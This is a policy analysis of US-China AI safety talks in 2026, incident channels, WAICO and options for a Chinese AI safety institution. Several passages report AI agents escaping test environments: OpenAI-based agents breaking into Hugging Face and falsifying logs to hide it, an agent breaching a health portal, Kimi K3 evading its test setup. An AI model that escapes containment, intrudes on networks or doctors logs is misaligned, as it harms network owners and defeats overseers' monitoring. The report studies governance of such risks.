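Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Sheehan describes this as a joint announcement, but Asia Society notes that by June Beijing had presented it as a formal outcome of the summit and Washington had issued no matching statement. Liao Min, a Chinese vice-minister of finance, had reportedly discussed the arrangements with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent before the summit. The finance ministry has little to do with AI policy, so Liao's role probably came from his ministry's usual dealings with the US Treasury.

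Bessent's position largely explains why He Lifeng represented China in the AI dialogue. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations that produced the dialogue, and He Lifeng was already his Chinese counterpart. Sheehan had identified He Lifeng as Bessent's most logical counterpart and had expected either the NDRC, where He Lifeng has close ties, or the MFA to lead the working delegation.

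The first session took place in the United States in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations and a few days before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. MOFCOM's spokesperson announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held a dialogue on AI in Geneva, but this was the first under the trade mechanism. United Daily News' *China-US AI Dialogue Opens* reports that He and Bessent co-chaired it.

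After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about serious incidents, and another meeting by November. Berkowitz (2026) also reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House claimed both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Chinese media have continued to call it artificial intelligence.

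The September agreement left most of the substance for later. Wallstreetcn's *What the November China-US AI Dialogue Will Discuss* carries an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article proposed that the two governments agree on how to classify and grade risks, including which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report.

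Bessent's expectations overlapped with this list. On 10 November he said the two sides would probably exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The public accounts of what they agreed on AI do not match well:

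- Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Global Times (2026) relays this from Xinhua's account.
- Bessent told an American broadcaster the next day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. His wording varied between "any military decisions" and "major" military actions, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
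- Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

An agreement on all major military action would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement. Until China confirms the understanding, it rests on Bessent's word. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with the agreement but much more general, and he had said something similar in July.

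The promised second session of the AI dialogue was separate from the Shenzhen meeting. United Daily News reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November for the session, again under the trade mechanism. Three days before that date, a caption in an opinion article in Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still described the next round as planned for November. There is no public account of the session, so it is unclear whether it took place, whether He Lifeng led it for China, or whether the two sides agreed on anything. Another opportunity should come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

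### What the trade channel can deliver

A channel under He Lifeng has some advantages for China. As a vice premier, he can reach senior leaders more easily than a department head at the MFA. He and Bessent know each other, and their teams already meet regularly.

His authority is limited, though, because the CAC, MOST and the armed forces all answer to other leaders. Those leaders would have to cooperate if He promised to share test results or restrict military uses of AI. The military has its own reasons to be cautious. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to depend on AI recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people.

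Trade disputes could also disrupt the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, and both MOFCOM and the MFA objected. The US-China tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the truce collapses, officials may find it hard to keep discussing AI safety in the same set of meetings. But both governments value the trade talks, which may give the AI dialogue better protection than the Geneva channel had.

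Even in a calm discussion of testing, it would be unclear who should represent China. The United States could send the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, while China would have to choose among the CAC, MIIT's institutes, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CnAISDA. Asia Society suggests that the dialogue could force China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give them more power. The experience of 2024 supports this a little, since the prospect of a foreign meeting helped create CnAISDA. But it also suggests that China might respond by setting up another body that is useful for talking to foreigners but has no power at home.

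The two sides may also disagree about what testing requires. Chinese researchers have argued that they cannot properly assess a model's safety without access to it, which can sound in Washington like a request for American technology. Chinese officials can see American companies' close work with government testers as evidence that the companies are part of the national security state. For these reasons, Asia Society thinks biological, chemical and nuclear misuse might be the easiest place to start. Neither government wants those abilities to spread, while accusations of Chinese hacking make any exchange about cyberattacks more sensitive.

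Gilad Abiri's 2026 Caixin article *What Should the China-US AI Dialogue Discuss Next?* proposed that the talks turn instead to what developers must do before they release a system. This subject would suit the CAC better, because it already has a legal procedure to describe. It would also draw attention to that procedure's lack of tests for weapons, cyberattack and loss-of-control risks.

### What an incident channel needs at home

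The gap is clearest in the planned channel, which cannot work unless somebody in China knows about an incident, understands it and has permission to tell the Americans. The governments have not published its rules. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In a recent case outside China, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An agent at a Chinese laboratory could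 escape from a test in the same way and enter an American hospital's network.

The laboratory would first have to notice the escape and report it. Triolo says both countries would need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. China has part of such a system in the CAC's four-hour rule for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents. But the CAC wrote that rule for cybersecurity in general, and a laboratory might not think it applied to an experiment that went wrong on someone else's network. The 2023 measures on generative AI would not help, since they exempt research. The company might also keep quiet to avoid punishment or embarrassment.

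Someone would then have to check the report. The provincial office could pass it to the national CAC, and CNCERT has the technical background to investigate a computer intrusion. Investigators would need to work out whether the agent acted on its own or a person directed it, and whether it was still active. They could not rely entirely on the company's logs if the agent had been able to change them. Triolo expects the work to need dedicated technical staff, in existing safety institutions or a new regulator. The police and the Ministry of State Security could also claim the case, because it would involve a possible crime and a foreign network. No published rule settles which body would be in charge.

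China and the United States would also need a threshold for when to tell each other about an incident. China's domestic grades are a poor guide because they cover matters of no use to Washington, for example the breaches of socialist values in TC260's emergency guide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks the two governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. This distinction matters because a government may be willing to admit to an accident but is very unlikely to report its own intelligence operation.

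A threshold based only on harm would also delay some of the most useful warnings. If officials waited for the hospital to shut down, the Americans would probably know already. A warning that an agent had escaped and was still spreading would be more useful, but officials would have to send it when they knew less and could more easily be wrong.

Finally, an official needs authority to send the message. The MFA has the diplomats, He Lifeng's team has the relationship with Bessent, and the CAC would probably have the incident report. If all of them and the security ministries had to approve each message, as ministries do with a joint regulation, the warning could arrive too late. A faster system would let a duty officer notify Washington under rules the agencies had approved in advance. Sisson proposes that the gravest cases, such as those affecting the control of nuclear weapons, go quickly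 to both countries' leaders.

The same arrangements also have to handle warnings from abroad. If Washington warned Beijing that an AI agent was running on servers in China, the official who took the call would need to find the operator and have the system shut down. The CAC could probably do this for a public service. Its authority over a private copy of an open model or a research system is less clear, and it has none over a military system.

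Secrecy could weaken the channel even if both countries built all this. A useful report might reveal how a model found a software flaw, and intelligence agencies could exploit that flaw before anyone fixed it. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suspects September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow.

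### WAICO and its limits

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is China's most ambitious project in foreign AI policy. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where it would have its headquarters. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit that November. Foreign minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

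Any sovereign state may join, and WAICO's proposed mandate is mainly to spread access to AI, help poorer countries build their own capacity and narrow the gap between them and the leading powers. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared this design with 14 other international AI bodies and agreements. They scored how strongly each emphasised certain principles, from 0 to 1, and calculated an index:

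orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO and a statement on AI by the BRICS group of emerging economies had the highest scores in the sample, at +2.0. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes scored −1.0 and the European Union's AI Act −2.0. Only WAICO and the 2023 Chinese initiative that preceded it had universal membership, leaned clearly towards sovereignty and development, and did not test members' political values.

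The index does not show that WAICO ignores safety. An institution with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but none for rights, would still score +2.0. The action plan that Li presented with the proposal lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement, a small sample of prominent cases, and WAICO's description of itself before it had done any work. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University, which itself takes part in Chinese AI diplomacy.

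The same study gave WAICO one point out of five for its machinery. In June 2026 the organization had no secretariat, budget or voting rules. The founding agreement has since given it a formal basis and a first group of members, but WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

WAICO could eventually do some technical safety work, such as training testers from countries that have none, translating safety benchmarks, or helping members use common definitions when they report incidents. These tasks fit its development mandate and do not require secret information. Shanghai AI Laboratory is in the same city and could supply expertise, though no such arrangement is public.

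Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would be much harder for WAICO. It would need access to the models, specialists and secure facilities, and companies would have to trust it with information about their models' weaknesses. Because WAICO is open to every state, it is a poor place to share a method for getting a model to design a weapon. Its known sponsors are political leaders and diplomats, and the MFA has no testing staff to lend it.

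WAICO is also unlikely to take over the incident channel, because the United States would have to join it or at least cooperate with it. At the APEC summit, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China may still try to connect the two efforts. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestions for the November talks included giving more countries a voice, and Asia Society expects Beijing to steer AI governance towards the United Nations and organisations that China leads. If it does, the Americans would face the MFA's multilateral agenda in talks run by China's trade officials, while the agencies that regulate and test Chinese models would still have supporting roles.

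## Possible designs for a Chinese AI safety institution

China's leaders called for an AI safety supervision system at the Third Plenum but named no agency to run it. In July 2024 Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now heads a Tsinghua research institute, called for a Chinese AI safety institute, according to ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. China later set up CnAISDA, which has no power over companies.

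An AI law could settle the question. The national legislature included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control* reports.

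China could choose from at least seven designs. Scholars have proposed one, a central AI administration, in a draft law, and foreign analysts have suggested another, strengthening CnAISDA. The other five are hypothetical options based on powers and institutions that China already has, though officials may have discussed any of them in private.

Six criteria help to compare the designs. An evaluator needs the power to require tests, because a company with a worrying model has the most reason to refuse. It needs technical staff, and access to models before release, preferably with the safeguards switched off. Some distance from industry promotion makes an unwelcome result easier to report. Access to top leaders matters because a leading company would probably appeal against a delay. The evaluator should also be able to work with foreigners, who have more experience of some of these tests and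 face the same risks.

### What other governments have built

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly evaluated models, and this work also fed into research, standards and cooperation with other governments. Critics thought that the institutes might duplicate the work of existing standards bodies, and that their closeness to AI companies might affect their impartiality.

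China could assemble a testing team before deciding on its legal powers, as Britain did. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November, by which time the approach had begun to spread to other countries. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, was still testing new models in August 2026, when Kimi K3 got around its test environment. Testers can download an open-weight model like Kimi K3 without the developer's permission, but only after it has been released to the public.

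The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department and has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Asia Society reports that in April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. CAISI's technical skill gave it little protection from politics, and a Chinese institute without a powerful patron could be just as vulnerable.

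An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave American security agencies a larger role. Working with CAISI, they are to lead a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Participation is voluntary, but some in the industry fear that the process will become a licensing system. Asia Society is concerned that an evaluation built around cyberattacks could neglect biological risks and loss of control.

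Singer and colleagues noted in 2025 that Canada and France chose networks of existing institutions. Canada announced C$50 million for its institute in 2024, whereas CnAISDA has no known budget. Either institute may have changed since, but the Canadian case shows that a network can have its own funding.

The European Union's AI Office comes closest to combining evaluation with regulatory authority. It regulates the whole EU market for AI and has an AI safety unit, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to evaluate general-purpose models. China would need a similar institution if it wanted one body to test models and act on the results.

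### A strengthened CnAISDA

Asia Society would welcome a smaller, more powerful group of testers within CnAISDA, but there is no public sign that Chinese officials have taken up the idea.

IAPS's survey of Chinese institutions suggests how CnAISDA's members might divide the work. IAPS recommended CAICT as a counterpart for evaluations, Shanghai AI Laboratory for technical research and evaluations, and BAAI and a Tsinghua institute for international cooperation. It recommended TC260 for standards, but TC260 does not belong to CnAISDA. A stronger network would therefore need a formal link to TC260, as well as a secretariat, a budget, common test methods and agreements with companies on access.

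This is probably the easiest design to start, because no ministry would have to give up any powers. It would have experienced testers and the best foreign contacts. But access would remain voluntary, and DeepSeek's absence from the second round of safety commitments shows that an important developer can stay out. If several members offered tests, a company could choose the member it expected to be most lenient, unless they all used the same method.

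### An institute under the CAC

One hypothetical design is an institute under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It could run the catastrophic-risk evaluations that Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want regulators to require, or check the evaluations that companies run themselves.

This design would start with the most legal power, because the CAC can already keep a public AI service off the market. It would also have direct access to Cai Qi and little duty to promote the industry. The CAC seems increasingly interested in AI safety. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, one of its senior officials, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

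China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on the safety of AI agents. The standard behind the filing tests is only recommended, so a mandatory one would have more legal force. If the new standard included tests of what an agent does with tools and network access, those tests would be more useful to a CAC institute than a bank of questions.

Staffing would be a problem. CNCERT's engineers understand computer intrusions, but the CAC would have to recruit or borrow people who can judge whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The CAC would also have to protect these specialists' time, because managers could easily move them to more urgent content cases. An official campaign against forbidden content produces many cases every month, while a dangerous frontier model may appear once a year or less.

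Foreign institutes might hesitate to share sensitive methods with the CAC, whose director is also a deputy head of the Propaganda Department. They would want to know whether a discussion of *anquan* testing was about cyberattacks or political speech. A separately named institute with its own technical director could reduce this problem but probably not remove it.

### An institute under MIIT

This report also considers a national institute built on CAICT, although IAPS recommended CAICT as a contact for foreign institutes, not as the home of a national one. CAICT already has engineers and a testing platform, and IAPS thinks CAICT's leading role in the AI Industry Alliance gives it considerable influence over companies.

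MIIT would first have to choose among three of its own institutes. The safety benchmark that Chen reported in July 2026 belongs to another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre. CCID, the third candidate, has little connection with AI but says it provides testing services to the military industry. A contest among them could repeat the 2024 contest over CnAISDA on a smaller scale.

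MIIT could try to make testing compulsory through product certification, which it already uses for other technologies. Certification would suit phones, robots and factory equipment better than model weights on a website. MIIT would still need the CAC's help, or new powers, to block a chatbot.

MIIT's duty to promote the industry is a serious weakness, though the American CAISI also belongs to a department concerned with industrial policy. MIIT could give the institute a separate budget and let it report severe results directly to the State Council, so that officials responsible for industrial growth could not hold them back. Without some such arrangement, CAICT's ties to a ministry that promotes the industry would make companies welcome it as a tester, but might also lead outsiders to doubt its results.

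### An institute under the NDRC or MOST

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed the NDRC as the home of a testing institute, but its reported supervision of CnAISDA gives it a starting point. The NDRC's AI work seems to rely on task forces that borrow people from other ministries and local development commissions, according to Asia Society. It could assemble an evaluation team quickly this way. But the staff would eventually return to their own agencies, and frontier testing takes long practice with models that change every few months.

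The NDRC's control of investment could give an institute under it some influence over companies. The NDRC might, for example, offer public computing power only to developers that agree to testing. Companies that could pay for their own computing power would have less reason to agree. The NDRC also leads AI+, so the institute would have to report problems with a technology that the NDRC is spreading through the economy.

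MOST would be a more natural home for research. Japan set a precedent in 2024 by placing its safety institute under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. A MOST institute could fund research on how to test for loss of control, use the ministry's links with universities and work with foreign scientists fairly easily. It could also require tests as a condition of research grants. But it would have no power over a private company that did not want a grant, and another agency would make any decision on a release.

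### A classified evaluator

The Ministry of State Security or the police could test models in secret, perhaps with military help. This option is also hypothetical. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has called for a platform to monitor AI risks, but in the published passages he does not call for testing models before release.

Secrecy has advantages for some tests. A complete account of how a model broke into a power company would help attackers, and developers and foreign governments could learn from a published threshold which abilities the testers could detect. The benchmark in the American order is classified for this reason. China's security agencies also have hacking experts, direct channels to the top leadership and no duty to help companies sell AI. Companies would find it hard to refuse them access.

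But an agency that also carries out cyber operations may want to keep using a flaw that a model finds. The American National Security Agency has both offensive and defensive duties, and Asia Society considers it an unlikely participant in early talks with China despite the agency's strong AI expertise. Foreign governments would probably be even less willing to send test methods to China's foreign intelligence service.

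Chinese companies might also not know what to fix if an agency stopped a release and kept the evidence secret. A narrower role for the agency would avoid some of these problems. A public institute could do most of the testing and pass only the most sensitive work to cleared specialists, as the United States does with nuclear risks.

### A National AI Office

In August 2023, a team led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research academy, proposed a central administration for AI in a model law. The team wrote the model law as a reference for legislators, and it has no legal effect. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation.

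Article 12 would put a National AI Office in charge of AI "development and management", with local counterparts. Its main tool would be a Negative List of AI products and services that need a permit. The procedure would work like this:

1. The Office draws up the list and updates it regularly, weighing each product's importance to the economy and society against the harm it could cause if somebody attacked it, tampered with it or obtained it illegally.
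2. A company applies for a permit before it develops or offers a listed product. It submits a safety assessment and shows that it has qualified staff, technical controls and an emergency plan.
3. The Office makes a preliminary check within 10 working days and decides within 45 days of accepting the application, with a possible extension of 10 days.
4. The company applies again if technical improvements or new uses change the risks.
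5. The Office can suspend or revoke the permit after a major incident or repeated violations.

A company that worked without a permit could be fined up to 4 per cent of its previous year's revenue. Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many services, would also need an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise their research.

The scholars' permit would reach much further than the current rules in one respect, because it would apply from the start of development, while the 2023 measures on generative AI exclude research and internal use. The draft is looser for products off the list. Their providers would file within 10 working days of offering them, apparently after launch, whereas a chatbot now needs clearance before launch. How strictly a product is regulated would therefore depend almost entirely on the list, and the draft does not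 specify which abilities would put a model on it.

Specialists raised other problems in DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. Mingli Shi said the National AI Office was meant to prevent "nine dragons governing water", a Chinese expression for many agencies claiming authority over one subject. She warned that this had already happened with personal data. Scholars had asked for a new data protection agency, but the eventual law made the CAC the coordinator and let several regulators keep their own powers. In her view, the Office would need explicit powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and the law would have to limit the existing agencies' powers.

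Qiheng Chen asked which AI harms existing laws cannot address, since the answer would set the limits of the new regulator's authority. Frontier risks are a good candidate, because the current filing tests largely omit them. An office confined to those risks would also take less authority from the CAC and MIIT than one responsible for all AI.

Another weakness is that the Office would have to both develop AI and control it, a conflict that MIIT and the NDRC already have. The United States once gave its Atomic Energy Commission both tasks for nuclear power, and later created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. China could separate the two tasks from the beginning by leaving the promotion of AI to the existing ministries.

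Zhou, Cao and colleagues revised their proposal in *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, published in June 2025. They kept the Negative List, called for "technically capable supervisory bodies" and added provisions on open-source AI, which Qiheng Chen had found missing from the first version. Neither text shows that the government supports a new agency. Scholars' drafts sometimes shape Chinese laws, but an early proposal on personal data that the same academy finished in 2005 left little trace in the law that took effect in 2021.

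### Local AI bureaus

Some Chinese cities already have a single agency for AI. Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments* reports that Wenzhou opened the first municipal AI bureau in September 2025. Zhuhai opened one on 9 December, and Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou with nearly 8,000 AI-related companies, did so later that month.

These local AI bureaus exist to promote the industry. Wenzhou's writes the city's AI plans and coordinates computing power, data and algorithms. Zhuhai's finds uses for AI and plans supportive policies, and Haizhu's is meant to attract leading companies. Qiu Weiming of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association told Xinhua that such bureaus would also help with safety, ethics and privacy, but none of the duties Xinhua lists involves testing models.

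The bureaus are still relevant to the case for a National AI Office. Yu Lihui, who represents the Haizhu bureau, said the bureau would help with "fragmented management, scattered resources and a lack of strategic coordination", which is close to the scholars' argument for a single national agency. Local officials evidently find that argument persuasive when the task is to help companies. But getting agencies to share out computing power and find customers together is much easier than giving one of them the power to stop a product, so the bureaus' success would be weak evidence that a safety regulator could work.

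### A party commission with a technical office

The leadership could also set up a party commission or a smaller leading group for AI, with a technical office to test models or arrange for others to test them. This is a hypothetical design modelled on the existing cyberspace and science commissions.

A commission chaired by a member of the Politburo Standing Committee could give instructions to the CAC, MIIT and the security ministries. None of the other designs has authority over all of these bodies. The commission could obtain a model from almost any company and settle disputes about its release. The chair would still have to balance growth against safety, but could make that choice for the whole government.

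But senior leaders have little time to read test results, and party commissions usually leave regulatory detail to ministries. The technical office would do most of the work, so it would need the same specialists as any other institute. It would also need a state name and published powers, as the CAC has, so that companies would know which state body had legally ordered them to stop.

A party office would be an awkward partner for foreign safety institutes. It could leave cooperation with them to CnAISDA, but CnAISDA's members would then need permission to discuss the office's findings.

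### How the designs compare

These ratings assume that the new bodies have the powers described above and that every other design starts with its host's current powers. The ratings are estimates, and they are least certain for the security services.

| Design | Power to require tests | Technical staff | Access to models | Distance from promotion | Access to top leaders | Work with foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
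| Strengthened CnAISDA | None | Strong | Voluntary | Mixed | Indirect | Strong |
| CAC institute | Strong for public services | Moderate | Good before public launch | Good | Strong | Weak |
| MIIT institute built on CAICT | Weak | Strong | Good but mostly voluntary | Poor | Moderate | Good |
| NDRC institute | Weak | Weak | Through funding | Poor | Strong | Moderate |
| MOST institute | Weak | Weak at first | Through research grants | Moderate | Strong | Good |
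| Classified evaluator | Probably strong | Strong on hacking | Probably strong | Good | Strong | Poor |
| National AI Office | Strong for listed products | Would have to recruit | Strong for listed products | Poor as drafted | Depends on its rank | Moderate |
| Party commission | Strong, through ministries | Would have to recruit | Strong | Depends on the chair | Strongest | Weak |

The institutes with the best testers have the least power over companies, so dividing the work among several bodies looks more promising than giving it all to one. The CAC could require the tests and decide whether models can be released, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory could carry out the tests, and security specialists could handle the most dangerous parts. This arrangement would use the staff China already has, but it would work only if the CAC had to act on a severe result within a fixed time. Otherwise the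 testers could send warnings in a more organised way but would have little more power than they do today.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose a Chinese developer plans to publish a new model's weights in two weeks. In final tests, the model breaks into a simulated hospital network, moves from machine to machine and shuts down equipment without human help. It succeeds in only some runs, and the engineers disagree about whether it could do the same to a real hospital. A competitor is about to release a similar model.

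A wrong decision about whether to release a model's weights could do harm either way. The company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas it can withdraw a chatbot. But open models also help defenders. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the July attack by OpenAI's agents because more restricted American models had proved less useful.

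Under current rules, the developer could probably publish the model without telling anyone, because the filing duty does not clearly cover published weights. The proposed export ban on some hacking systems might change that, but someone would still have to show that the model was good enough at hacking for the ban to apply.

Three of the designs would handle the case differently:

| Design | Who learns of the result | Who can delay release | Who decides |
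|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened CnAISDA | The developer, and the network's testers if it shares the model | The developer; officials through informal pressure | The developer |
| CAC institute | The developer, the institute and the CAC | The CAC, if its rules cover published weights | The CAC, probably after consulting other agencies |
| National AI Office | The developer, and the Office through the permit application | The Office, if the model is on the Negative List | The Office, or whoever conducts a national security review |

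A strengthened CnAISDA would depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. The developer might ask Shanghai AI Laboratory to repeat the test, and the laboratory might find that the model succeeds more often with its safeguards removed. The testers could then advise the company to wait, and they could warn their contacts in the ministries. If an official called the company, it would probably listen, since it needs good relations with the state. But no rule would require the testers to report the result or an official to act on it, and a company that expected a bad result could avoid one by not sharing the model.

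A CAC institute would work better if the CAC extended its filing requirement to published weights. The developer would have to submit its test results, and the institute could repeat the tests with help from CNCERT. The CAC could refuse clearance until the developer had reduced the danger, or allow the developer to offer the model only through its own servers, where the developer could watch for misuse. MIIT might object that the delay would help a foreign competitor, and State Security might ask for the details of the attack. The CAC would have the legal authority to decide, but if the company were famous, the CAC's director would probably consult Cai Qi first.

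If the CAC kept its present filing rules, the institute might see the model only when the company launched a chatbot based on it. By then the weights could have been public for weeks.

The National AI Office could learn of the model much earlier. If it had put models of this kind on the Negative List, the developer would have needed a permit before starting work and would have had to assess safety during development. If new hacking abilities changed the risks, the developer would have to apply again. The Office could summon the company, ask for an explanation and have a professional institution audit it. Under Article 54, the company could avoid suspension by promising to correct the problem in time, as long as it could effectively prevent the harm. That makes sense for an online service, but such a promise would do little good once the weights were public, so the Office would have to order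 a delay before then.

If the model was not on the list, the Office might not receive a filing until 10 working days after release. The model could be left off by mistake because the criteria for the list mention harm from products obtained illegally, while anyone could obtain published weights legally.

The Office might not make the final decision even on a listed model. Article 52 requires a security review of AI activities that may affect national security, and the result of that review is final. A model that can attack hospitals without help would almost certainly need one. The draft AI law leaves other national rules to determine how the review is conducted, so officials it does not name could decide the most dangerous cases instead of the Office.

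## What the existing bodies would have to agree on

An AI safety institution in China would need a rank, staff, money and legal powers, and no ministry can grant itself all four. The Central Institutional Organization Commission, a party body, oversees an agency's rank and how many people it may employ. Its office drafts the "three determinations", a document that lists the agency's duties, departments and posts. The Ministry of Finance provides the annual budget. The NDRC strongly influences central investment, which could include a computing cluster for testing models.

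Under the State Council's Organic Law, the premier proposes a new ministry or commission, and the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee between annual sessions, decides whether to create it. The State Council can create a lesser agency itself, such as a national bureau under a ministry. The Party leadership approves large changes first, and usually makes them as a package at the start of each five-year legislature, as it did in 2018 and 2023. The next legislature begins in March 2028, a few months after the Party congress. A National AI Office that took authority from several ministries would probably have to wait until then.

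Officials who do not want to wait have three easier options. They can give an existing unit a second name, so that the same staff work under two titles. They can set up a public institution, a state-run organisation that provides a service such as research, as CAICT does for MIIT. Or they can register an association, which normally needs a supervising body and at least 30 organisations or 50 individuals as members. CnAISDA's eight founding members would be too few on their own.

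| Route | Main consent needed | Likely powers |
|---|---|---|
| New ministry or commission | Party leadership, State Council and legislature | Issues rules as the equal of other ministries |
| Agency under the State Council, or national bureau under a ministry | Party leadership and State Council | Regulates within its assigned duties; a national bureau usually ranks below a ministry |
| Second name for an existing unit | Host body and staffing authorities | Those the unit already has |
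| Public institution | Host body and staffing authorities | Tests and advises; regulates only if a law or regulation authorises it |
| Registered association | Supervising body and Ministry of Civil Affairs | Organises its members and writes voluntary codes |

The easier routes need less consent because they take little staff or authority from existing bodies. Giving an existing body a second name moves no staff, and an association cannot give orders to a company that another agency regulates. A new body that can stop a product overlaps with the authority of the CAC, MIIT or the police, and it needs their help to enforce its decisions.

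The Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries from creating a licence through their own rules, so a true permit for frontier models would need a national law, or a regulation or decision from the State Council. The CAC's procedure is officially only a filing, although it works much like a permit.

A public institution can still be powerful if a law gives it authority. The China Securities Regulatory Commission was formally a public institution for decades, until it became a government agency in 2023, but it could police the stock market because the Securities Law gave it the authority to do so. A testing institute could also start as a public institution and receive powers later, provided that the other agencies did not object.

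### The National Data Administration as a precedent

The National Data Administration is the closest recent precedent, because its creation in 2023 moved work from the CAC to a body under the NDRC. Under the reorganisation plan the legislature approved that March, the CAC handed over the planning of a "digital China", the promotion of smart cities and the sharing of information between sectors. The NDRC also gave the new agency some of its own work, including the national big-data strategy.

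The CAC kept its authority over data security, personal information and transfers of data abroad. It mainly lost the job of promoting data use, which may have been easier to accept because that work suited it least. Sheehan notes that the CAC had focused on regulating data, "not unleashing it".

Liu Liehong's appointment as first director is only weak evidence for the political compromise that Sheehan suspects. Liu had been a deputy head of the CAC, but he later became a vice-minister at MIIT and was chairing the state telecoms company China Unicom when the government appointed him. His background may have reassured the CAC, or he may simply have been a well-qualified candidate whom several agencies knew. The division of duties is better evidence of a compromise, though top leaders could have imposed that division.

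The CAC has some reason to regret the arrangement. In November 2026 the National Data Administration published draft rules on data for AI, with 12 measures. According to etnet, the rules would require AI companies to prevent output that endangers national security, infringes other people's rights or departs from mainstream values, and to set up procedures for emergencies and complaints. An agency that the leadership created to build a data market is now drafting rules on what AI systems produce, which has been the CAC's main concern. The CAC may therefore want much tighter limits on the duties of any new AI body.

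Creating the agency also left open who would do the practical work. The government has since set up China National Data Group, a state-owned company backed by telecoms operators and power utilities, to develop and sell data resources. The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* reports that the National Data Administration keeps responsibility for policy and rules. The company answers to the commission that supervises state-owned enterprises.

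The National Data Administration is a poor comparison for an AI safety institution for three reasons. It is meant to promote growth, which nearly every ministry wants, while a safety body would sometimes cause delays. It also took over existing functions, along with officials who knew the work, whereas a body that tests frontier models would have no existing department to take over. Finally, the 2023 plan changed many agencies at once, so leaders had more ways to compensate an agency that lost functions than they would have if they created a safety body on its own.

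### Host agency and scope

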